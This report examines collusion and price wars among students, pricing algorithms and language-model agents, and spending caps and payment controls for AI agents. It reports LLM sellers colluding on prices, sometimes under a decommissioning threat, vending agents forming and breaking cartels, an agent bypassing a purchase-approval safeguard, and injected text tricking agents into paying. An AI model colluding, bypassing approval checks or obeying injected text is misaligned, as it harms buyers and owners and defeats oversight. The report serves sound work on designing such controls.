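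Sellers can also choose to hold little capacity. In Knittel and Lepore's model, colluding sellers keep spare capacity to punish cheating when capacity is cheap, and hold little when it is expensive, which limits the temptation to cheat. An investigator who takes low capacity as given may conclude that the sellers are just short of stock. Colluding owners could likewise blame their limited sales on an official cap on each selling agent.

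### Students with more and less capacity

*Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets* (Fonseca and Normann, 2013) tested almost exactly the worked example. In each market, two or three students sold to 300 simulated buyers, who would each pay up to 100 for one unit. Production cost nothing, and the students saw all the prices after each period. Each market ran for at least 30 periods and then had a 5 in 6 chance of continuing after each one, so the future mattered enough for collusion to be possible in theory.

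There were six markets for each combination of capacity and number of sellers. The table leaves out the first ten periods, when students were still learning. All 300 buyers always bought, so the collusion index can come straight from average prices, with 0 for competition and 1 for monopoly. (Fonseca and Normann's own index runs the other way.)

| Sellers | Total capacity | Competitive price | Observed price | Collusion index | Periods in which every seller charged 100 |
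|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 350 | 84.3 | 85.0 | 0.04 | 16% |
| 2 | 402 | 69.1 | 78.4 | 0.30 | 1% |
| 2 | 450 | 55.2 | 60.5 | 0.12 | 2% |
| 2 | 500 | 40.2 | 54.0 | 0.23 | 2% |
| 2 | 600 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.40 | 1% |
| 3 | 348 | 70.0 | 73.5 | 0.12 | 0% |
| 3 | 402 | 37.0 | 64.7 | 0.44 | 0% |
| 3 | 450 | 0 | 41.7 | 0.42 | 0% |

Prices fell as capacity rose, with the average price between two sellers dropping from 85 to 40 as total capacity went from 350 to 600. The collusion index is misleading on its own here. It was lowest under the tightest cap, where prices were highest, because that cap had pushed the competitive price so close to 100 that collusion could add almost nothing.

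The high index at large capacities doesn't reflect much deliberate collusion either. Sellers tended to undercut one another in steps until the price was so low that one of them did better by returning to a high price, and then the undercutting began again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle. The average price in such a cycle should be halfway between its top and bottom, and in most of the markets the observed price was closer to that midpoint than to the competitive price.

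Successful collusion was most common under the tightest cap, though most of those cases came from a single pair of students. Students in the tightly capped two-seller markets also tried to collude more often, setting a price of 100 in 31% of cases, compared with 4% at the largest capacity.

Adding a third seller helped buyers more than theory suggests. When any two of three sellers are too small to serve the whole market, collusion should need a w of only one third, compared with one half for two sellers. Yet the sellers in groups of three never all charged 100, and at a total capacity of 402 their average price was about 14 lower than that of pairs. An operator who wants lower prices therefore has better evidence for admitting another seller than for capping the existing ones.

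### Learning algorithms with a fixed inventory

Software that sets prices might collude where students didn't. Friedrich and colleagues modelled two airlines that each have a fixed number of seats to sell before departure. Prices were set by two common learning algorithms, PPO and DQN. Each round of training lasted 20 periods and began with every seat unsold. PPO trained for 1,000 rounds and DQN for 50,000. Each airline had enough seats to sell 440 in every period.

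At first the algorithms priced competitively, because each one's rival was still choosing prices almost at random. Prices rose gradually as the rivals became more predictable. Over the last tenth of training, the collusion index averaged 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN. Both averages are lower than in similar studies without inventories, so the inventory limit may have made collusion harder to learn.

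It also raised the competitive price. The first row of the next table comes from applying the study's demand formula to sellers with unlimited seats, and the profits in the other rows are calculated from the study's prices and sales. Each seat costs the airline 1.

| | Price | Seats sold per period by each airline | Profit per period for each airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, unlimited seats | 1.47 | 471 | 223 |
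| Competition, 440 seats per period | 1.69 | 440 | 305 |
| Full collusion | 1.93 | 365 | 338 |

The inventory limit alone adds 82 to each airline's profit. An index of 0.43 corresponds to a profit of about 319, so the collusion PPO learned added roughly another 14. Passengers lost far more from the shortage of seats than from the algorithms' collusion.

Smaller inventories reduced the index further, but they also brought the competitive price closer to the monopoly price, and the two are equal at 365 seats per period. Giving the airlines unequal inventories, or hiding each one's remaining seats from the other, did little to prevent collusion.

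Shorter selling periods reduced collusion without making seats scarcer, because sellers had fewer chances to punish each other's price cuts. In theory, a fixed departure date should rule out collusion entirely by backward induction, since nobody can punish a price cut made on the last day. But the DQN sellers undercut each other only near departure and kept prices up earlier.

These algorithms need a lot of training before they collude. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) cut the training time from about a million periods to 50,000 with a more modern algorithm and no capacity limits, but that is still about six years if prices change every hour. Even then, the algorithms had learned punishments that made undercutting unprofitable in only 36% of tests. Language models have already been trained on text about cartels, so they can start colluding much sooner.

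### Language models that agree on prices

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five buyers and five sellers, all language models, trade in a simulated metals market for 30 rounds. Each lot of metal was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so the researchers took 90 as the competitive price. When a bid met or exceeded an offer, the lot sold at the price halfway between them. In some sessions, the sellers could message one another.

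Messages made GPT-4.1 sellers coordinate more and ask for higher prices. The average trade price was 90.5 with messages and 87.7 without, although with only ten sessions of each kind, the true gap could be much smaller. But the sellers' total profit was lower with messages, at 451 compared with 613. Much of the harm came from lost trades. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests about 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150.

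These sellers already had an order limit, since each agent could trade only one lot per round. There were as many buyers as sellers, so a seller that lowered its price could sell its own lot but not take a second buyer. If each seller could have supplied five lots, one seller could have served the whole market at 89, and holding out for a higher price would have been riskier. The researchers didn't vary the limit, but the worked example suggests that relaxing it would do more to lower prices than tightening it.

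Messages from the agents' principals and regulators had a larger effect. Some sellers' chief executive threatened to decommission them if their margins slipped. Other sellers learned that a regulator was reading their messages and could revoke their licences. When the regulator detected strong collusion, it limited all sellers' messages to five characters.

| | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| Neither | 90.5 |
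| Regulator only | 86.2 |
| Chief executive only | 96.3 |
| Both | 96.2 |

The regulator lowered prices only when the chief executive was not pushing for profit. Some sellers used what was left of their messages to send single characters such as a downward arrow, which could have been a signal to cut prices.

Agents have formed open cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a longer simulation run by the company Andon Labs. Several models operate vending machines at the same location, and Futurism reports that this leads to price wars. The models compete for a simulated year and can email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

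Behaviour has varied a lot between models, even those from one company. The table covers four models from Anthropic.

| Model | Price collusion |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Formed cartels, but less than earlier models |
| Claude Fable 5 | The only model to initiate collusion in its games |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Rejected collusion about 30 times and never took part in four games |

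The first row comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the second from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, and the other two from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5 may have had fewer invitations to collude than Opus 5, because it faced different rivals and neither of them colluded. Still, behaviour changed completely from one model to the other, with no reported change in how much money the agents could use.

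Many of the cartels were fragile. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces. A cap on stock could make such agreements last longer, because an agent that breaks a truce profits only from the extra goods it has to sell. But the cap would also weaken retaliation.

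A stock cap would be more clearly useful against another of Fable 5's plans, which was to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer. An agent that can hold only enough stock for its own machine can't supply a rival's. However, a tight budget for the rival could help the plan succeed, since a competitor short of cash has more reason to accept such an arrangement.

### Price wars and thin capital

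Some language models, when running competing firms, undercut each other until the firms go out of business. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms that sold the same product for 365 days. Each firm started with $500 and paid $1 per unit for stock, $2 a day in overheads and a daily tax of 5% of its cash. About 30 customers arrived each day, and each bought from the cheapest of a few firms chosen at random. A firm whose cash fell below zero left the market for good.

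The table shows what happened when customers compared three firms and all five firms ran the same model, in three runs for each model.

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Average final price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

Gemini's firms cut prices below their unit cost of $1. Once most had failed, the survivors charged more than three times that cost, so buyers gained from the price war only while it lasted. Sonnet's firms avoided both outcomes and charged $1.94. A firm selling six units a day needs about $1.33 per unit to cover its stock and overheads before tax, so a regulator might see Sonnet's price as either a healthy margin or mild tacit collusion.

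Every firm in every run started with $500, so the experiment can't show directly whether less money would have brought bankruptcy sooner. The rules do allow a rough calculation. A firm that sells six units a day at $0.80 loses $1.20 on the units and pays $2 in overheads, so it loses $3.20 a day before tax.

| Starting cash | Days until bankruptcy | Days until bankruptcy without the tax |
|---|---|---|
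| $100 | 18 | 31 |
| $250 | 31 | 78 |
| $500 | 42 | 156 |
| $1,000 | 55 | 313 |

Firms with less money go bankrupt sooner. In this simulation, the daily 5% tax on cash hides most of the effect because it takes more from firms that have more cash, but few real businesses pay such a tax. Without it, halving a firm's money halves the time in which its owner could notice the losses or its rivals could raise their prices. If owners set different budgets, the agent with the most money is likely to outlast the others and then be able to charge what Gemini's survivors charged.

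A cap on stock would work differently from a cap on cash. A firm that wins all 30 customers at $0.80 loses $8 a day before tax. If it could buy only ten units a day, it would lose $4, and the other 20 customers would have to buy from firms with higher prices. Undercutting would win less business, so agents would have less reason to start a price war. But the cap would still apply after all but one firm had failed, and the remaining firm could serve only a third of the customers.

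Instead of using caps, Karten and colleagues instructed some firms never to sell below cost and not to follow competitors' price cuts. When all five Gemini firms had these instructions, bankruptcies fell from 87% to 7%. The instructions failed when customers compared all five firms. More than 65% of firms then went bankrupt, whichever model they ran. Fine-tuning a small model on the same task worked better. In its training runs, the share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%, with a price of about $2.

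Software outside the model could enforce part of the instruction by blocking any sale below cost. That would stop the worst losses, though a firm selling at cost would still lose $2 a day in overheads. A minimum price that every seller knows about would also help a cartel. Refusing to match rivals' price cuts, which saved firms here, would keep prices high in a market where sellers were already colluding.

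### Fines for colluding

A fine makes collusion less profitable without restricting how much anyone can sell. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested fines in a market where two firms each chose how much to produce of the same two products. The more they produced, the lower the price. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each making mainly a different product.

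In 90 runs, the firms had no rules against collusion. In another 90, their prompts contained a written ban. In the last 90, a separate program monitored each firm's output and issued warnings, then fines, then suspensions. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200. Firms that returned to normal competition could earn credits that reduced their fines. The researchers used three models, both in matched pairs and against each other, and graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

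| | Average grade | Runs with severe collusion | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.1 | 50% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.0 | 44% | 76,711 |
| Enforced fines | 1.8 | 6% | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. Enforcement worked for every combination of models, but the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines.

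The grades measure how far the firms divided the market, not what buyers paid. The program used much the same measures to decide when to fine the firms, so they had a direct incentive to improve their grades even if prices stayed high. The drop in profit doesn't prove that buyers paid less, since the fines may account for part of it.

An earlier experiment, which the study was designed to replicate, illustrates the problem. In that experiment, the price of a product was 100 minus half the total output, and making a unit cost one firm 40 and the other 50. Under competition, the firms would together make about 73 units of each product and charge about 63. Agents often settled on roughly 80 units from the firm with lower costs and 5 from its rival. The market was then extremely divided, but the formula gives a price of 57.50, which is lower than the competitive price.

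Firms in all three conditions had a capacity limit, so having one doesn't prevent market division. In the earlier experiment the limit was 100 units per firm, which would rarely have restricted anyone because a competitive firm would make only 73 across both products. A limit of 60 would have reduced competitive output but still let each firm supply the full monopoly quantity of its own product, which is also 60.

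A separate limit on each product, which is closer to a position limit, might work better, though nobody has tested it. If no firm could make more than 47 units of one product, a firm alone in a market would leave many buyers unserved, and the price would rise to 76.50. Its rival, with a cost of 50, would then have a stronger reason to break the agreement and start producing. But if the rival stayed out anyway, buyers would pay more than the monopoly price of 70.

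### Choosing between caps and fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for a fine to deter collusion:

chance of detection × penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

If collusion earns a firm an extra $200 per round and the program detects it half the time, the penalty must be worth at least $400 to deter it. A capacity limit works without anyone having to detect collusion or tell it apart from ordinary high prices. Its main drawback is that it applies equally to sellers that would never have colluded, which then have less to sell and charge more.

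For an operator who mainly wants low prices, the evidence favours fines and generous capacity. The students in Fonseca and Normann's experiment charged less when they could supply more, and limiting the learning algorithms' inventory raised their profits more than collusion did. Enforcement has so far worked only in markets with two sellers and a program that could track every unit produced. An owner could also easily evade a cap on each seller by running several sellers under different names.

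Capacity limits make more sense against price wars, where the aim is to stop agents selling large amounts at a loss. Such a limit should leave each agent enough cash to survive a bad period, since even a short price war can bankrupt agents with tight budgets and leave one seller with a monopoly. For example, a platform could restrict how much stock an agent buys per day while letting it keep a larger reserve for overheads only.

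Limits on buyers may be more useful against collusion than limits on sellers. If each of the 100 buyers in the worked example used an agent that could pay at most 6, the sellers could not charge 10 even if they colluded. Collusion would still hold at the same value of w, because every profit in the example would shrink in proportion, but buyers would pay 40% less. Sellers might learn the limit and charge exactly 6, and if the price rose above 6 for reasons other than collusion, the agents would be unable to buy. No published experiment appears to have tested such limits with language-model buyers, although payment companies already offer caps on each purchase.

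## Spending limits on deployed AI agents

Payment companies sell spending caps to owners who want to limit their own losses. In a September 2025 post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton argues in a personal capacity that regulators could also use caps to govern AI agents through the payment system.

### Payments as a point of control

Denton compares payments to advanced computer chips. Governments can influence who trains powerful AI by controlling these chips, which are easy to count and come from only a few suppliers, but chip controls do less once a model is finished and in use. Denton thinks payments offer similar advantages at that stage. Every payment has an amount, and most pass through a small number of banks and card networks that can see and block them. These firms already do this to enforce sanctions and money-laundering laws, which have an effect even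 though some offenders get through.

Denton suggests five kinds of rule:

- Owners register the wallets that their agents control.
- Companies manage more tightly the software interfaces that agents use.
- Regulators restrict what agents' wallets can pay for, or cap the value or number of payments.
- Payment firms flag unusual payments and escalate them.
- Authorities arrange in advance to cut off agents in high-risk situations.

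People would keep their present freedom over their own accounts, and regulators could relax the rules if agents proved harmless. Cutting off payments could also shut down an agent that runs on several companies' computers in several countries and can't be stopped by turning off a single machine.

A spending cap is much weaker than an off switch. Denton worries that an agent with money could hire people, copy itself onto rented computers or buy advertising to sway opinion. Under a cap of $500 a month, it could still do each of these on a small scale.

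Cryptocurrency is the obvious gap, since an agent could hold and spend it without a bank. Denton replies that hiring, procurement and most other economic activity still depend on regulated firms. An agent that uses crypto must usually exchange it for ordinary money, and even decentralised networks tend to concentrate around a few exchanges and issuers. The agent wallets planned by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, are one example of this dependence. According to Fortune (2026), users will fund them by bank transfer, and the money will then become stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of the dollar.

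Agents' crypto payments are also still small. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* reports a study by Shengchen Ling and colleagues of x402, a protocol that lets a website request payment from a program. On one blockchain, they counted 136.7 million payments in 280 days, totaling $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each.

Denton's reply is weaker for an agent that earns crypto and spends it with sellers who accept it, because that agent never needs an exchange. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) notes that whoever has the private key to a standard crypto wallet has sole control of it. If the agent has the key, no company can decline its payments. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) warns that such access creates new ways for AI to cause harm.

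Even a regulator that counted every payment might also not know what agents were buying. Ling and colleagues classified 21% of the x402 payments as fictitious and 64% as transfers within groups of apparently linked wallets. They could trace only about $188,000 to services in the public catalogue, although services outside it may have received more.

Registration faces a more basic problem, because payment firms often can't tell an agent from its owner. Munday (2026), in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a later post on the same blog, says that companies use incompatible standards to identify agents. Many owners don't use these standards at all. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), the head of Mercury, which provides business accounts, says customers had already been giving its ordinary virtual cards to agents. A cap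 on agents' wallets wouldn't apply to those cards unless the owners disclosed that agents were using them.

### Prompts, applications and payment systems

The easiest way to limit an agent's spending is to write the limit in its prompt. This costs nothing and can include conditions that a bank couldn't check, but it works only if the model keeps track of its spending and follows the instruction. According to Denton, OpenAI's agent bypassed a safeguard that should have made it ask before making a $31 egg purchase.

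Models are also poor at predicting how much of a budget a task will use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded five models working on puzzles, searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse, then replayed each run and asked the model at every step how much more it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. In all four settings, every model underestimated the remaining need more often than it overestimated it. In runs that failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The experiment didn't test whether models obey a limit, but a model that underestimates how much it will need has little reason to economise.

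A developer can instead put the limit in the application, the ordinary code that runs the model and carries out its actions. That code counts spending regardless of what the model writes, although it can have bugs. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system that tracks an agent's tokens, tool calls and dollars. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with a budget of 100 could give −50 to a helper and end up with 150. That version also ignored a dollar budget that had run out. The developers fixed both bugs in the next release.

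A bank, card company or wallet provider can also enforce the limit by declining the payment. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends putting hard limits as close to the wallet as possible. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, similarly advises developers in *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* to enforce budgets outside the agent's own loop, so that nobody can get around them by manipulating the prompt.

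A payment provider, such as a bank, knows the amount and the seller but may not be able to tell ten useful purchases from ten attempts at the same one. The application can recognise a repeated request, but the provider's cap still holds if the application fails, so an owner has good reason to set limits in both.

### Reserving money before paying

Suppose an agent has a daily budget of 200 and a cap of 50 on each payment. It has spent 180 today and requests a payment of 20. The software compares 20 with the payment cap, then 180 + 20 with the daily budget. Both checks pass, so it reserves 20, makes the payment and records the final amount. If the payment fails or costs less than expected, the software releases the unused money.

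The reservation seems redundant until two payments of 20 arrive together.

| | Available when the software checks payment A | Available when it checks payment B | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No reservation** | 20 | 20 | 220 |
| **Reservation** | 20 | 0 | 200 |

Unless the software reserves the money for payment A, it can check payment B before it has recorded A and approve both, even if together they exceed the limit. It must also compare each request with the limit and reserve the money in a single step, or it could check payment B in between.

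Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, produced this failure with real model calls. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. The software estimated that each call would cost 31 units, but each cost 23. Without reservations, all three calls went ahead in each of 30 trials and together cost 69 units. With reservations, the software set aside 31 units for the first call, which left 29, so it refused the other two.

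That kept spending within the limit, but 60 units would have been enough for two calls. After the first call finished and the software released the 8 units the call hadn't used, 37 would have been available. An agent that waited and asked again could have made the second call.

A lost connection can leave it unclear whether a payment went through. The software should keep the money reserved until the payment's status is confirmed. Releasing the money before then could let the agent overspend, and sending the payment again could mean paying twice.

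Model calls are harder to budget for than ordinary purchases because the price depends on how much the model writes, so many tools count the cost afterwards. Khan tested five of these tools with a 2-cent limit on an agent stuck in a retry loop, and the agent overspent in every run. Three of the tools limited the number of steps instead of the money spent, and the other two checked spending only after each call.

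The 30 runs per tool were nearly identical, so they provide little more evidence than one run. When calls run one at a time, a check after each call also overshoots the limit by only one call, which matters if the limit is 2 cents but hardly at all if it is $500. Khan's own software, which reserved money before each call, never overspent, and neither did a four-line counter that reserved money for a single agent. Reservations can still be too small for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual cap on output doesn't cover.

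### Limits on offer in late 2026

Several companies offer cards and wallets made for agents. Mercury launched its Agent Cards in August 2026. A business sets the budget, permitted sellers and spending categories, and the system declines any other purchase. The agent can't raise its own limit. PYMNTS reports that Ramp, another financial technology company, offers similar cards through Visa. PayBox, from the crypto payments company MoonPay, works with Claude and ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2026), users put money into it in advance and can restrict it to purchases under $100 or have it notify them before each purchase.

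OpenAI has moved more cautiously. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported in June that users would be able to cap spending, restrict sellers and require approval. In November OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which requires the user to approve every purchase, according to *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026).

Shops can impose limits too. In October, Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles, which the company planned to launch within a month. Customers can approve every purchase or let the agent buy on its own up to a limit (The Straits Times, *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, 2026). *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) gives $50 and $100 as example limits and reports that the agent never sees the customer's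 card number.

Amazon's shop blocks outside agents, which amounts to a spending limit of zero. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab also stop outside agents from moving customers' money. Schwab says it blocks at least ten unauthorised login attempts by agents each week.

In August, AWS made a payment service for agents generally available to developers. Each payment session has a maximum spend and an expiry time, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*. The service checks every payment against the session's budget before signing it. A session covers one interaction with an agent, so the cap doesn't limit the owner's total spending across sessions.

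Cloudflare's planned wallets would cap each agent's total spending. In Cloudflare's example, a company allows every employee $100 a week for AI use. When Cloudflare announced the wallets in August, customers could only reserve a name for one. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) criticises the controls for covering only single payments and leaving sequences of payments to the application. A weekly cap would limit the total cost of a sequence, but it wouldn't detect an agent buying five versions of the same report.

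Owners need to know whether a budget for model use stops the agent or only sends an alert. After an alert, the agent keeps spending until somebody reads the alert and acts, which nobody did at Knight Capital. Anthropic's monthly spend cap is a hard limit, and Khan notes that Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for accessing models, can cut off a session that reaches its budget. AWS advises developers to check budgets before each call and to set them for each reasoning cycle, task and day.

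No company appears to have published figures on whether its spending limits reduced losses or how many useful purchases they blocked. AWS quotes satisfied customers, but none gives a number. Walmart could produce better evidence fairly easily, because Agent Profiles keep agents' orders separate from the customer's own. It could assign different default limits at random, then compare returns, complaints and refused orders.

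### Documented overspending

Khan has collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from public bug reports in 21 open-source projects for building or running agents, dated from 2023 to April 2026. One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which had become stuck in a loop while compacting its conversation history. In a third project, a model that monitored an agent used up to 2 million tokens in one call.

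Retry loops were the most common cause, accounting for 27 of the 110 reports in Khan's wider collection, which also includes requests for missing budget controls. The exact count is uncertain because two people who sorted the reports by cause agreed only moderately.

Small charges add up quickly when an agent keeps retrying a failed call. If each attempt costs 5 cents and the agent retries every ten seconds, the owner pays $18 an hour, or $864 over a weekend. A budget of $20 a day would stop the agent after 400 attempts each day, which takes a little over an hour. A rule that stops the agent after five identical failures would limit the loss to 25 cents. The budget is still useful as a backup, because the next loop may not repeat the same call.

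A similar calculation gives a rough idea of what caps would have saved in the real cases. The Claude Code user spent an average of $59 a day. A $20 daily cap would have limited the bill to $80 and saved at least $155. A total cap of $100 would have prevented about 95% of the other user's $2,150 loss. Both users would also have lost any useful work their agents did beyond the cap.

Khan's collection doesn't show how common overspending is, because it draws on projects that already had budget settings or complaints about cost. Khan also checked 20 popular projects chosen without regard to budgets and found likely cases in 12, although only one person classified those reports. Nearly all of this evidence concerns bills for model use, and no comparable collection appears to exist for agents that buy goods.

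Payments to sellers could produce the same kind of loop. Munday warns that agents may retry payments in unexpected ways or send too many requests. Cross also warns of prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page or in a message tricks an agent into paying. A compromised agent could pay repeatedly before anyone noticed. As with other loops, only a cap on total spending would limit the loss.

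### Bad purchases within the budget

Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, imagines asking an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer without checked bags from the airline's agent. The agent stays within budget, and every seller delivers what the agent ordered.

A lower cap wouldn't have helped, since an agent can book a bad holiday for $3,000 as easily as for $5,000. Wagman proposes that owners also give agents a mandate, a record of their priorities and of the decisions they want to make themselves. An instruction such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me" would have required the agent to ask before booking the flights. Software can enforce that rule if sellers label their fares clearly, but an instruction such as "somewhere near the beach" would be harder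 to enforce.

Google's payment protocol for agents records what a user asked for and approved, in a form that others can verify. Wagman points out that this record can't show that the agent understood the request or acted in the user's interest. EconoTimes notes that a completed x402 payment doesn't prove that the seller delivered anything.

It is also unclear who should pay for such mistakes. The user may have given a vague instruction, the model may have misread it, or the seller's agent may have taken advantage. Wagman says no rule assigns responsibility among them. Cross reports that sellers currently bear the cost of disputed purchases by default, under card rules written for human buyers. If that continues, owners may have less reason to set careful limits, because sellers will bear part of the loss.

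### When the limit is too low

A tight limit can waste money as well as save it. If a task costs $10 and the agent has to stop at $9, the owner may pay $9 for nothing. An agent that starts over the next day under the same cap will waste another $9. Khan saw the extreme case with a limit of about half a cent, when the software that reserved money in advance refused to make any calls.

Budget software can stop an agent before it reaches its spending limit if the software reserves more for each task than the task costs. Khan added budget software to Rig, a toolkit for building agents, and gave an agent 40 tasks with a total limit of 5 cents. The software allowed 22 tasks, which cost 4.04 cents in total, and refused 18. Each task cost about 0.18 cents on average, but the software reserved about 1 cent, so the agent couldn't spend the last 0.96 cents, which would have paid for about five more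 tasks. In other tests, asking the provider to count the tokens first made reservations nearly exact but added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to each call.

Some of the waste comes from tasks that were never going to succeed, and a fixed cap applies equally to these and to tasks that are nearly finished. Lin and colleagues tested a different rule on their recorded runs, stopping each run at the model's first report that the task had become impossible. The last column of the table shows how often these reports appeared in runs that succeeded.

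| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms on successful runs (share of estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 2.2% |

The rule lowered the share of successful runs by between 1.6 and 4.2 percentage points. An owner might accept that loss for routine searches but not for a repair that is holding up a whole team. The models also use tokens to answer the question at every step. Because they detect failure late, the rule can't replace a cap.

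AWS recommends slowing an agent down as it approaches its daily budget and saving abrupt cutoffs for individual sessions that are out of control. Slowing the agent gives its owner time to review the work and raise the limit if it is going well. This approach suits research or coding better than a purchase at a price that is about to expire.

Requiring approval above a certain amount also avoids a hard stop, but it takes up the owner's time. With a threshold of $20, an agent that makes 30 purchases of $25 will interrupt its owner 30 times, and a busy owner may start approving them without looking. Wagman thinks OpenAI's rule requiring approval for every purchase won't last, because an agent that always needs approval does little more than speed up checkout.

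Cloudflare argues that a small budget can give an agent more freedom, because an owner with only $10 at stake doesn't need to watch closely. Trying an online service may cost a few cents, so $10 is enough to compare many services. This works well for cheap experiments, but if a task requires a $400 flight, the owner has to either raise the limit or approve the payment.

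## Limits across many agents and accounts

A spending cap on one agent does not limit what many capped agents do together. Suppose 10,000 agents each buy or sell $1,000 worth of a share, with an equal chance of either. The price responds mainly to the net order, which is total purchases minus total sales. If the agents decide independently, most of their orders cancel out, and the typical net order (one standard deviation) is $100,000. If any two agents' decisions have a correlation of just 0.1, it is about $3.2 million. With N agents, the formula is:

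typical net order = order size × √(N × (1 + (N − 1) × correlation))

A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice in any one pair of agents, because the two make the same choice 55% of the time instead of 50%. The last column of the table shows the lower cap on each agent that would bring the typical net order back to $100,000.

| Correlation | How often two agents agree | Typical net order | Cap needed |
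|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $0.1 million | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | $1.0 million | $100 |
| 0.1 | 55% | $3.2 million | $32 |
| 1 | 100% | $10 million | $10 |

A $1,000 cap on each of 10,000 agents keeps their net order from exceeding $10 million. But lowering the cap per agent achieves little if more agents join to trade the same money and their orders are correlated. Dividing $10 million among 10,000 agents instead of 100 cuts the typical net order from $1 million to $100,000 if the agents trade independently. If their orders have a correlation of 0.1, it falls only from $3.3 million to $3.2 million.

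### How alike agents' decisions are

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, use a related formula to work out how many independent forecasters a group of agents is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

By this formula, the 10,000 agents with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to only ten independent traders with $1 million each. Begin and colleagues tested small open models on quiz questions. Copies of the same model made errors with an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 40 copies to hardly more. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.40, which makes ten agents running different models equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters.

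Part of the similarity seems to come from preference training, which steers a model toward preferred answers. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. But the questions were about common misconceptions, so the models' errors may be more alike than their ordinary decisions.

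Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the trading decisions of seven models in 64 market situations. Sensible traders should all buy when a share is priced below its value, so the researchers removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and value. Their figures for the remaining part imply an average correlation of about 0.5 between models. They averaged each model's decision over five tries, which removes some randomness, so single trades would probably be less correlated.

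More capable models behaved more alike in this test, while having the same developer made no significant difference. But seven models form only 21 pairs, and the pairs overlap, so the evidence on both points is weaker than the reported statistics suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared far more models and found that those from the same developer did agree more often when both were wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer also gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions both got wrong, with no publicly known link between them. An owner who picks models from different companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

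*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Part of any such correlation comes from events that surprise everyone, but that is also true of the figures for people. The next table shows the typical net order in the example if the agents' trades were as alike as the decisions in each study.

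| What the study compared | Correlation | Typical net order |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters' errors | 0.1 to 0.3 | $3.2 million to $5.5 million |
| Quiz errors of different small models | 0.40 | $6.3 million |
| Trades of different models | About 0.5 | About $7 million |
| Quiz errors of copies of one small model | 0.68 | $8.2 million |
| Forecasting errors of three large models | 0.77 | $8.8 million |

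Only the figure from Ross and colleagues concerns trades, so the other rows are a rough guide.

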